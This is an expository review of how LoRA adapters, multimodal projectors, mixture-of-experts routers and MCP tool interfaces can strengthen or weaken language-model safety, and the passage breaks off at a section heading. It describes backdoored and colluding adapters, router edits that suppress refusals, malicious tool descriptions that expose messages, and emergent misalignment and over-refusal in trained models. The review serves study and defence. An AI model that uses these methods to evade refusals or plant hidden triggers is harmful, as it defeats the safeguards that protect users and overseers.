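# Adapters, projectors, routers and tool interfaces as places to strengthen or break the safety of AI models

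## What connector modules are and how their effect on safety is measured

Connector modules are small components that join the larger parts of an AI system or change how those parts work together. Four kinds are common in systems built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents. Adapters adjust a trained model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Projectors feed images or sound into a model that otherwise handles text. Routers select which parts of a very large model process each piece of text, and tool interfaces let a model call outside software such as a search engine or a calendar.

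Adapters, projectors, routers and tool interfaces are all tiny compared with what they connect, and developers often get them ready-made from someone else. They therefore seem convenient places to add a safety measure or to break one, and the same module may be convenient for both.

### Language models and refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the models used as examples below). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while the vectors inside the model, called activations, change with every input. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

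Developers train a model in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. They first train the model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers and on human comparisons between answers. Safety training happens mostly in these later stages. Its most visible result is refusal, in which the model declines a request that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. Any test of a safety measure also has to check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a list of harmful requests.

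Refusal leaves a measurable trace in the activations. To find it, researchers run the model on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers, record the activation vector h at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average of h over refused prompts) − (average of h over answered prompts)

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies this recipe to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a single activation near the end of each prompt. The result is the refusal direction, r, and r̂ is r scaled to length one. Replacing an activation h with h − (r̂·h)r̂ removes the part of it that points along r, while replacing h with h + αr̂ adds the direction with strength α. Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing the direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and adding it causes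 refusals of harmless ones.

Later work suggests that models have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or vague instructions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's internal signal that a request is harmful is separable from its signal to refuse. Some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safety training) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. A change in the refusal direction is therefore evidence about refusal, and only indirect evidence about whether the model has detected the harm.

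### What goes into each module and what comes out

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, takes the same input as an existing weight matrix and adds a correction to that matrix's output. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x gives W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The rank is how many numbers A passes to B, so a rank-8 adapter computes its correction from eight numbers. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. After training, an operator can add BA to W₀ and run the model with no extra computation, then subtract BA to recover W₀. This makes adapters easy to swap and share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) points to a growing supply of ready-made ones on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

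A projector converts the vectors from an image or audio encoder into vectors that the language model can process as if they were words. It is usually a multilayer perceptron, a short sequence of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step between them. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. In one, a small set of learned query vectors selects and compresses the encoder's output. In the other, designers build extra attention layers into the language model, which leaves no separate part to swap out. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with coverage through 2026, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train one network on text and images together for their newest model families, and that the projector in such designs is smaller, more spread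 out or absent. Findings about projectors therefore apply most directly to models that developers assemble from separate pieces, many of them open.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router uses a token's activation vector to score several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and only the highest-scoring ones process the token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixtral 8x7B, in which every layer has eight experts and a router consisting of one matrix. The router multiplies the vector by that matrix, keeps the two highest of the eight scores and converts them into weights that sum to one. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the two chosen experts' outputs. The other six experts do not process the token, so each token uses only 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

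A tool interface gives the model a list of available tools, receives the calls the model writes, and returns the results for the model to read. The leading standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard and describes how a request passes from the user's application to the language model, then to a client library that translates it into protocol messages, then to a server, and finally to the tool. Under the MCP specification, a tool definition contains a name, a schema for the tool's parameters and usually a description in ordinary language. The model uses these and the conversation to choose which tool to call, though the specification recommends that a human always be able to deny the call. In July, the Model Context Protocol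 (2026) project announced a revision that removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now carries its own identifying details.

### How small they are

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. The projector of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, turns vectors of length 1,024 into vectors of length 4,096. It uses two matrices, 1,024 by 4,096 and 4,096 by 4,096, which together hold about 21 million numbers. Mixtral has 32 routers, each a 4,096 by 8 matrix.

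| Module | Numbers in the module | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,536 | 16.8 million in that matrix | 0.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 projector | about 21 million | 7 billion in the language model | 0.3% |
| All routers in Mixtral 8x7B | about 1 million | 47 billion in the whole model | 0.002% |
| Tool description | none: a few lines of text | – | – |

A module's parameter count is a poor guide to its influence. Every token passes through a router at every layer of Mixtral, and in LLaVA-1.5 everything the language model receives from a picture comes through the projector. There are also other ways to measure the size of a change than counting parameters. An experimenter could alter all of a module's parameters very slightly or a few of them drastically, and rewriting a tool description changes no parameters at all. Anyone claiming that a small change had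 a big effect therefore needs to specify how they measured the size of the change.

### Leverage, fragility and the matched control

Leverage is how much a change at one place alters a model's behaviour, compared with a change of the same size elsewhere. Fragility is how easily safe behaviour that depends on one place is lost when someone alters that place, bypasses it or gives it unusual input. A module can have both. For example, a developer might train an adapter that makes an unsafe model reliably refuse harmful requests. If training the same number of parameters elsewhere achieves much less, the adapter has high leverage. But the new safety is also fragile, because anyone who holds the weights can subtract the adapter's weight update, BA, and recover the unsafe model. If the adapter instead runs on a company's own server, where customers can only type requests, they can't remove it this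 way, but its leverage is the same.

A large effect doesn't by itself show that a connector has special leverage over safety, or that an edit to it affects safety specifically. If an edit to the projector halves a model's refusals, but an equally large edit to some middle layer does too, the projector has no special leverage and the model is just easy to disturb. If the edit also wrecks the model's ability to process pictures, the missing refusals may be a side effect of general damage. The remedy is a matched control, in which the experimenter makes a change of the same size somewhere else, or at random, and compares the results.

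In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) made selected experts unavailable in five mixture-of-experts models and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts. In OLMoE, a small open model, disabling 21 of 1,024 experts cut refusals from 34 to 9. They had picked those experts by how strongly the model's predictions depended on the router weights that select them. Refusals increased when they instead disabled 21 experts at random, averaged over ten draws, or 21 that harmful prompts used disproportionately. To test whether depth explained the result, they also ran a control that matched the number of experts disabled in each layer, and refusals rose to 44. These controls indicate that neither the number of disabled experts nor their depth accounts for the drop. OLMoE originally refused only about a third of the harmful prompts, so the 74% relative fall amounts to 25 prompts.

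These controls compare experts only with other experts, so they cannot show whether a router has more leverage than an attention layer, or a projector more than an equally large part of the language model. Wang and colleagues call the projector a "high-leverage attack surface" because it is much smaller than its neighbours yet determines what the language model receives from them. This argument from the projector's position is plausible, but establishing leverage in the sense used here also requires comparing the projector with an equally large part of the language model.

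### Who can reach the module

How much a fragile module matters depends on who can access it. The most limited form of access is sending the model inputs, such as typed requests or images. NIST separately lists a variant in which the inputs are web pages and documents that the model takes in as it works. Someone with more access can supply a component, such as an adapter, a projector or a tool, for others to install. The widest access is having the weights, which lets a person change any number in the model. Everyone has this access to openly released models, and companies that sell fine-tuning give their customers a restricted version of it.

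The significance of an edit to a connector module depends on who makes it. An owner who removes refusals by altering a router could also have used ordinary fine-tuning, so the result is more useful for understanding how refusals work than for identifying a new danger. Supplying a compromised component is different because the victim never chose an unsafe model. In the scenario that Wang and colleagues study, a developer downloads the encoder and the language model from their official sources but takes the projector from a stranger. The stranger has planted a backdoor in it, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. To carry out the attack, the stranger needs only to supply the projector and later send the trigger through the finished product's normal interface. An attack through tools can require even less access. The NSA recounts a demonstration in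 which, without any change to the model's weights, tool descriptions on a malicious server led an AI application to expose WhatsApp messages that it could reach through a different, trusted server.

### What counts as a successful attack

Most of the evidence on fragility is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. Studies compute this rate in quite different ways. A common version counts a request as a success if a judge accepts any one of up to K responses, so the rate depends heavily on K. If each try is independent and succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, or about 60% for K = 90.

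The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much. The simplest judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in several ways. Translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching. When a second model graded the answers by a rubric that gives refusals zero and rates other responses for how specific and convincing they are, the figure was 2.7%. On Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three targets, the two figures were 96% and 0%. The researchers read the final responses from one of the older models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which phrase matching counts as a success because it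 contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help an attacker.

Rubrics and trained classifiers also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges against human labels, including on 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, 73 of which people had labelled real successes. The best judge, which splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. A judge that gives one overall verdict had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were failures by the human standard. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel, so the attack success rate it reports, 26%, is close to the 22% found by human labelling even though it misjudged many individual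 responses.

The worst error in measuring attacks on connector modules is counting garbled or off-topic text as success. Editing a router or projector can damage a model so badly that it stops producing sensible sentences, including refusals. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would then report that safety had collapsed, even though an attacker would have gained nothing usable. Siddiky and colleagues guarded against this by labelling every response by hand as a refusal, a real answer or degraded text, and none of the responses in their suppression experiments was degraded. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another study of mixture-of-experts models, reports success at three levels of strictness. The strictest requires a harmful answer to be well formed, on topic and specific.

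## How low-rank adapters weaken safety training

A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are the two thin matrices that training produces. If the rank is r, A has rows a₁ to aᵣ and B has columns b₁ to bᵣ, and the correction for an input vector x is

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

Each product in brackets is a number that measures how far x points along one row of A, and it sets how much of the matching column of B the adapter adds. A rank-8 adapter therefore adds a mixture of eight fixed directions, and only the amount of each varies from token to token. At rank 1 the correction is (a·x)b, the fixed direction b scaled by one number per token.

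A low rank doesn't guarantee that an adapter leaves safety training intact. It limits how many directions the adapter can use, but not how large the correction along them can be. Doubling one of the two vectors in a rank-1 adapter doubles the correction without changing the rank. A single direction can also be enough to affect safety. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing the refusal direction from a model's activations. Subtracting that direction from a matrix's output is a rank-1 change, because everything subtracted lies along a single line.

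### What a rank-1 adapter reveals

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) studied how a model learns to reason at length, using rank-1 adapters because they are simple. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. They attached a rank-1 adapter to each of the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in every layer, for a total of 448 adapters that each produce one number per token. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

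The team trained these adapters on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and compared the adapted model with one in which training could change every weight. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 23%, the adapted one 50% and the fully trained one 60%. The adapters produced 73% of the full gain on that test, 86% on a second mathematics test and 90% on a set of hard science questions.

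With so few numbers, a researcher can examine each one. For each number, the team collected the 64 passages where it was largest and had a language model describe what the passages shared. One number was consistently large on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use to begin a correction. Another was large on single-letter variables in mathematics, and another on the position numbers in the names of molecules. These examples are hand-picked, and only 22% of the 448 numbers had one clear meaning, roughly the rate for individual neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the 448 numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Of its roughly 2,000 entries, 62% had one clear meaning.

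Knowing when a number is large doesn't show what effect it has. Removing all the feed-forward adapters pushed the score below the original model's on one of the three tests, while removing all the attention adapters still left the model better than the original. The feed-forward adapters were therefore responsible for most of the improvement. But when Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by strengthening single directions, the results were inconclusive, and noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength.

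The method also gets harder to apply as the rank rises. At rank 1, BA determines a and b except for their scale. At rank 16, many different sets of rows and columns give the same BA, so no single row has a special meaning. Most adapters in the safety studies below have ranks of 8 or more.

### Refusals lost during ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers first warned in 2023 that fine-tuning could undo safety training. Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and Lermen and colleagues reported that adapter training efficiently undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) summarize this early work as showing that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when every training example is harmless.

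They then measured the effect themselves by training adapters on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and giving the adapted models harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. A separate classifier judged whether each response was unsafe. Llama-2-chat-7B gave no unsafe responses before this training. Afterwards it gave them to 24% of the requests with a rank-16 adapter and 32% with a rank-32 adapter. The rise was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.4% to about 10%. Rank had no consistent effect, since the larger adapter did more damage in one of the four models and less in the other three. The results also depended on the training data. When Llama-2-chat-7B was trained on commonsense reasoning questions instead, it gave unsafe responses to between 6% and 9% of the requests.

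To find out why, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of the original Llama-2-chat-7B to distinguish harmful requests with safe replies from ordinary exchanges. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. When they ran the same probes on the adapted models, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. Their explanation is that adapter training shifts the activations that normally trigger a refusal, so the rest of the model no longer responds to them.

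The probes show that the activations moved, but not that information about harm disappeared, because a new probe fitted to the adapted model might find it elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an adapted model may still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why harmless data should disturb safety at all. Suppose that one component of a weight matrix, W_S, responds most strongly to harmful prompts, and that harmless training prompts activate it too, with a total strength above some amount γ. Let G be the gradient of the training loss, which sets the direction in which training moves the update. Then

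‖W_S Gᵀ‖ > γ·σ

The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix, and σ is the smallest singular value of the loss gradient at the layer's output, which is the smallest factor by which that gradient stretches any vector. The left side is the overlap between the training step and the safety component. If γ and σ are both above zero, the two overlap and training disturbs the component.

This result is weaker than it may look. If σ is very close to zero, as it can be, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The overlap has a size but no sign, so the argument is equally compatible with training that strengthens refusals. The argument also doesn't depend on low rank, because G is the gradient for the whole matrix, so if it explains why adapters weaken refusals, it explains the same for full fine-tuning.

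Training on harmless data sometimes strengthens refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained standard adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 82% to 95% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and went from 100% to 99% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the training data included 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs, 5% of the total, the refusal rates fell to 4% and 6%, respectively.

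| Model | Training data | Judge | Unsafe or unrefused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | Alpaca | classifier | 0% | 24–32% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | Alpaca | classifier | 0% | 14–16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | classifier | 1.4% | 9–12% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Alpaca | classifier | 48% | 72–83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | refusal phrases | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | refusal phrases | 0% | 1% |
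| Llama-3.2-3B | same size, 5% harmful | refusal phrases | 18% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | same size, 5% harmful | refusal phrases | 0% | 94% |

The two studies differ in the models, the amount of training and the judge, so the table doesn't show which of these caused the different results. It suggests that accidental damage from harmless data depends heavily on the circumstances, and that a small share of openly harmful data does far more damage.

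Training on harmless data can still weaken newer models, though. In the same survey, Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that trains a model far too long on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Refusals of 50 harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% in the Llama model and from 100% to 22% in the Qwen model. The attack changed all the weights instead of using an adapter, which is further evidence that the weakness isn't specific to adapters. The experiment identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, so it may have counted off-topic text from the overtrained models as successful attacks.

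### Whether a low rank favours broad changes

One argument that adapters are worse for safety than full fine-tuning is based on their rank limit. Betley and colleagues (2025) used adapters to train a model to write insecure code, and found that some of its answers on unrelated subjects became malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, proposed that the adapters were part of the cause.

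Writing insecure code only when asked for code, and otherwise behaving as before, is a narrow skill that a low-rank adapter has little room to learn. The adapter can more easily amplify something broad that the model already has, such as a malicious character who would write insecure code among other things. By this reasoning, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank can't learn much of anything and one of very high rank has room for the narrow skill.

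Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. The models got steadily better at predicting insecure code as the rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as the hypothesis predicts.

But the effect was tiny. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the pattern came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one about the model's wish. Significant misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, where it should mostly vanish under the theory. Above rank 192, Cundy had to compress the model to fit it into memory, so part of the fall in misalignment at high ranks coincides with a change in precision. The same memory limit prevented full fine-tuning, the comparison that would test the idea most directly.

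Two other results fit the hypothesis without confirming it. The rank-1 reasoning adapters recovered most of the benefit of full training with very few parameters, which would make sense if they mainly brought out abilities the model already had. Backdoors, by contrast, are narrow by design, because the hidden behaviour should appear only with the trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used the same 25 poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor in adapters of three ranks. It worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on the ordinary task hardly changed. A higher rank seems to give an adapter more capacity to learn a narrow trigger. However, the model was a small classifier, and a backdoor differs from emergent misalignment.

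If Cundy is right, lowering an adapter's rank as a precaution could backfire by replacing a narrow fault with a broad one. There is not yet enough evidence to base a choice of rank on.

### Backdoors in shared adapters

The damage described so far affects people who do their own training. Many others download adapters that somebody else trained, so adapters have a supply chain. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, while the model takes up 14 gigabytes. People may well try an adapter from an unknown source even if they would never install a complete model from one.

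A malicious adapter spreads only if it's also useful. Liu and colleagues added backdoors to coding and mathematics adapters to test whether this made them less useful. One backdoor made the model bring up Amazon in answers to questions about OpenAI. This happened in 85% of answers with the compromised coding adapter and in none with the clean one. The compromised adapter scored 19.4% on coding, compared with 19.8% for the clean adapter and 17.4% for the original model. A second backdoor made answers about Joe Biden more negative, cutting a positivity score from 73 to 30 out of 100, again without harming the coding score. A user who tested either adapter on coding problems would have seen the expected performance.

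The team then deleted parts of the mathematics adapter to locate the backdoor. Deleting the feed-forward part cut the rate of Amazon mentions from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score held steady. Deleting any one of the attention parts left the rate at 75% or more. The result was less clear for the Biden backdoor. Deleting the feed-forward part raised positivity from 32 to 69, but deleting one attention part alone raised it to 63. Feed-forward matrices in this model are larger than attention matrices, so an adapter of the same rank has more parameters there, and some of the difference may reflect how much the team removed.

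Lelle reached a similar conclusion about location more directly, using a backdoored classifier meant to flag malicious instructions in user prompts. A trigger phrase made the classifier label such prompts harmless. Replacing the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix in the middle-to-late layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to one of the attention matrices made no meaningful difference.

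Adapters are also easy to combine. Each is a correction added to the weights, so a user can load two at once and get W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, a later version of the 2024 work, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They trained one backdoor adapter and merged it with several useful adapters without further training. Each merged adapter kept both the backdoor and its useful skill. An attacker could therefore take popular adapters from a public site, add the same backdoor to each and upload them again with almost no extra work.

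*JailbreakLoRA* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) targets safety training itself. The trigger in its adapter makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, after which the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. Learning the attack and learning several useful tasks interfere with each other during training, so the method balances the two. The paper reports a 16.0% improvement in attack success over earlier adapter attacks and a 16.5% average improvement on the ordinary tasks. Attackers therefore seem able to train away most of this interference, which might otherwise have served as a natural defence.

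Further safety training after the download doesn't reliably fix the problem. In their survey, Li and colleagues used adapter training to give two safety-trained models a backdoor that suppressed refusals. With the trigger, attacks succeeded 82% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 56% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Without it, both models refused all 50 harmful requests. The researchers then trained both models on 50 examples of correct refusals. Attack success with the trigger fell to 6% for the Qwen model but rose to 88% for the Llama model. The Llama model still refused every request without the trigger, so testers who didn't know the trigger would not have seen it fail.

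### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

Sihao Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that pass a safety check individually but fail once a user merges them. Ding trained pairs of adapters for three open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B. Each pair had one adapter for writing in Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics, and each adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as its model.

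On harmful requests from AdvBench, models with a single adapter had attack success rates close to the original's, often 0%. With both adapters, the rate in Qwen2.5-7B was 100% by one automated judge and 91% by another, and in Llama3-8B it reached 98%. The merged models answered ordinary harmful requests without a trigger. The attack succeeded less often on HarmBench, a harder set of requests, probably because its training had used AdvBench. The merged models refused no more than 3% of harmless requests and scored close to the originals on general knowledge, so general damage doesn't explain the missing refusals.

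Merging models or adapters can weaken safety by itself, so Ding also ran a control to test whether loading any two adapters together would have the same effect. When Ding merged each adapter in the pair with an unrelated coding adapter, the model largely kept refusing, so the collapse depended on that particular pair.

Two adapters that are harmless separately can be harmful together because their effects on the model's behaviour don't simply add, even though their weights do. Suppose a model refuses as long as some internal score stays above a threshold, and each adapter removes 60% of the margin. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, but not with both. Ding's measurements roughly fit this picture. Each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more probable but barely changed the probability of a refusal, which fell sharply only when both were present.

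The same thing happens in image generators. In *LoRango* (2026), two adapters that each perform an advertised function, such as adding a visual style, change the image in a way the user didn't ask for when loaded together. One adapter writes a faint code into the activations, and the other has two components that cancel each other out unless the code is present. The study isolates the effect of combining adapters S and P with a simple formula:

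interaction = y(S and P) − y(S) − y(P) + y(neither)

Here y is a numerical description of the output for the same prompt and random starting point. If the two adapters' effects simply added together, the result would be zero.

The matched pair produced the attacker's image 98.7% of the time in SDXL, a widely used open image generator, and 97.9% of the time in an older one. Single adapters produced it between 2.8% and 4.6% of the time. With four such pairs in circulation, combining halves from different pairs triggered the attack in only 0.5% of cases. Loading up to four unrelated adapters alongside the matched pair weakened the attack a little, but it still succeeded at least 87% of the time, so a user who customises heavily would remain exposed.

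A site with 10,000 adapters can't feasibly rule this out in advance, because it would have to test about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. The person who merges adapters has a much easier job, with only one resulting model to test, and a short list of harmful requests would expose Ding's attack. The attacker also needs somebody to load exactly the right set. Recommending that people use the adapters together would help, but each additional adapter makes it less likely that anyone will load them all. In Ding's experiments two adapters were enough, and a fourth added almost nothing.

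### Detectors that read only the weights

Testing a model's behaviour works poorly when the trigger is unknown, so several groups have tried to spot malicious adapters from their weights. The approach relies on singular values. Any rank-r update can be split into r independent pieces, each a single direction in and a single direction out, and the singular values σ₁ to σᵣ are the strengths of these pieces in descending order. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate an update's strength in a few pieces. They measure this with

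E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

and with the entropy of the strengths, which is low when one piece dominates. For two pieces with strengths 9 and 1, E is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33. For two equal pieces, E is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69.

The detector adds three more measurements: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and how strongly its entries cluster around zero with a few extreme outliers. It takes all five measurements from each of the four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple statistical classifier uses the resulting 20 numbers to label the adapter clean or backdoored. For each of three model families, the team fitted the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, and it classified all of them correctly in every family.

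Perfect separation on 100 adapters does not rule out errors on others. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%, even if the test adapters were a random sample of real ones. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, so even a 1% rate would flag thousands of clean ones.

A bigger concern is that the test adapters closely resembled those used to fit the detector. The backdoored adapters in both groups used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare token and a short phrase, at the same poisoning rates. The standard adapters also had the same rank and modified the same layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that clean and backdoored adapters were much harder to tell apart in the early layers they tried. They also acknowledge that the detector needs labelled examples for each model family and assumes an attacker who isn't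 trying to evade it. The detector uses only attention matrices, so it couldn't detect a backdoor that left them unchanged. The experiments by Liu and by Lelle placed most of the backdoor in the feed-forward part.

Lelle tested how well weight-based detection carries over to new settings, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single statistic, the spread in update size across the model's matrices, had an AUC of 1.0. On the 7B version it fell to 0.65, though the exact figure is uncertain because the comparison had only four clean adapters. No similar statistic did better than 0.70. Random differences between training runs affected the larger model's weights more than the poisoning did. The cutoff for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter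 at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. The failure on the larger model is more serious than the rank problem, which is easy to fix because the rank is recorded in the adapter's files.

In this experiment, detection worked less well on the larger model, which was also easier to attack. Five poisoned examples gave the backdoor a 58% success rate in the 7B model and 0% in the 1.5B model.

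Lelle had more success with a detector that runs the model on varied opening phrases and looks for suspicious changes in its answers. Thresholds from the small Qwen model worked without adjustment on the larger one and on a small Llama model. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector still caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters with no false alarms. Its weakness is that someone must choose the phrases. A backdoor trained on one citation of an internet standard responded 96% of the time to citations of any document in that series, but only 17% to similar-looking citations from other standards bodies. With a different trigger, one of the detector's two statistics failed entirely.

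*PEFTGuard* (2024) reports more encouraging results for weight-based detection. This earlier detector learns directly from adapter parameters. According to its developers, it works on adapter types, ranks and backdoor attacks not seen in training, and withstands attempts to evade it. The failures Lelle reports involve simple statistics, and a learned classifier may well pick up patterns that those miss. Even so, the evidence supports using weight-based detectors as a first filter for familiar kinds of backdoor, but not treating a clean result as proof of safety.

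Harmful combinations of adapters are even harder to detect. Ding scored the paired adapters with a measure from Safe LoRA, a repair method that compares an adapter's update with the weight changes made by safety training. The pair's score fell between those of a benign adapter and a harmful one, with no clear gap on either side. The detectors above might do better, but they look for signs of a trigger, and Ding's adapters have none. A detector could score the merged update instead of each adapter separately, though it would need examples of harmful and harmless merges to learn from. For attacks like Ding's, it is simpler to send the merged model harmful requests and see whether it refuses. That test would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger as well as the merge.

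## Using adapters to add or preserve safe behaviour

An adapter can also strengthen refusals. The best evidence comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training a model to reason often weakens its safety. The usual remedy is further training on refusals, but this makes the model somewhat worse at reasoning. Researchers call this loss the safety tax.

### Refusal training with a rank-1 adapter

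Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid the safety tax. They used three open models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. They trained two versions of each model, one by changing all the weights and the other through rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices.

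The researchers measured safety on the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and on BeaverTails, a public collection covering 14 kinds of harm, and a separate classifier judged the answers. They tested reasoning on the 2024 AIME, the hard science questions in GPQA, and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Full training made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the Llama model slightly worse on AIME, while the smallest model improved.

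Some of the performance lost through full training seems to come from over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully trained models often refused harmless programming problems unless the test's format pushed them to write code.

They then looked for the smallest adapter that would do the job, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Each feed-forward block in this model has three matrices of equal size, known as the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on programming. Adapting only the gate or the down projection worked less well. Finally, they restricted the up-projection adapters to 16 of the 48 layers:

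| Layers adapted | Balance of safety and reasoning |
|---|---|
| 5–20 | noticeably worse |
| 17–32 | as good as all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA, slightly behind on programming |
| 25–40 | noticeably worse |

The middle-layer version has about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002% of the model. The three groups of layers have the same number of adapter parameters, so they serve as matched controls for one another, as do the three projections. Comparing the groups therefore gives good evidence that the middle layers influence refusal more than the early or late ones do.

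The comparison between adapters and full training is not well matched, because the two changes differ in overall size as well as in rank. The tests also used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the new refusals hold up under attack.

### When a low rank protects other abilities

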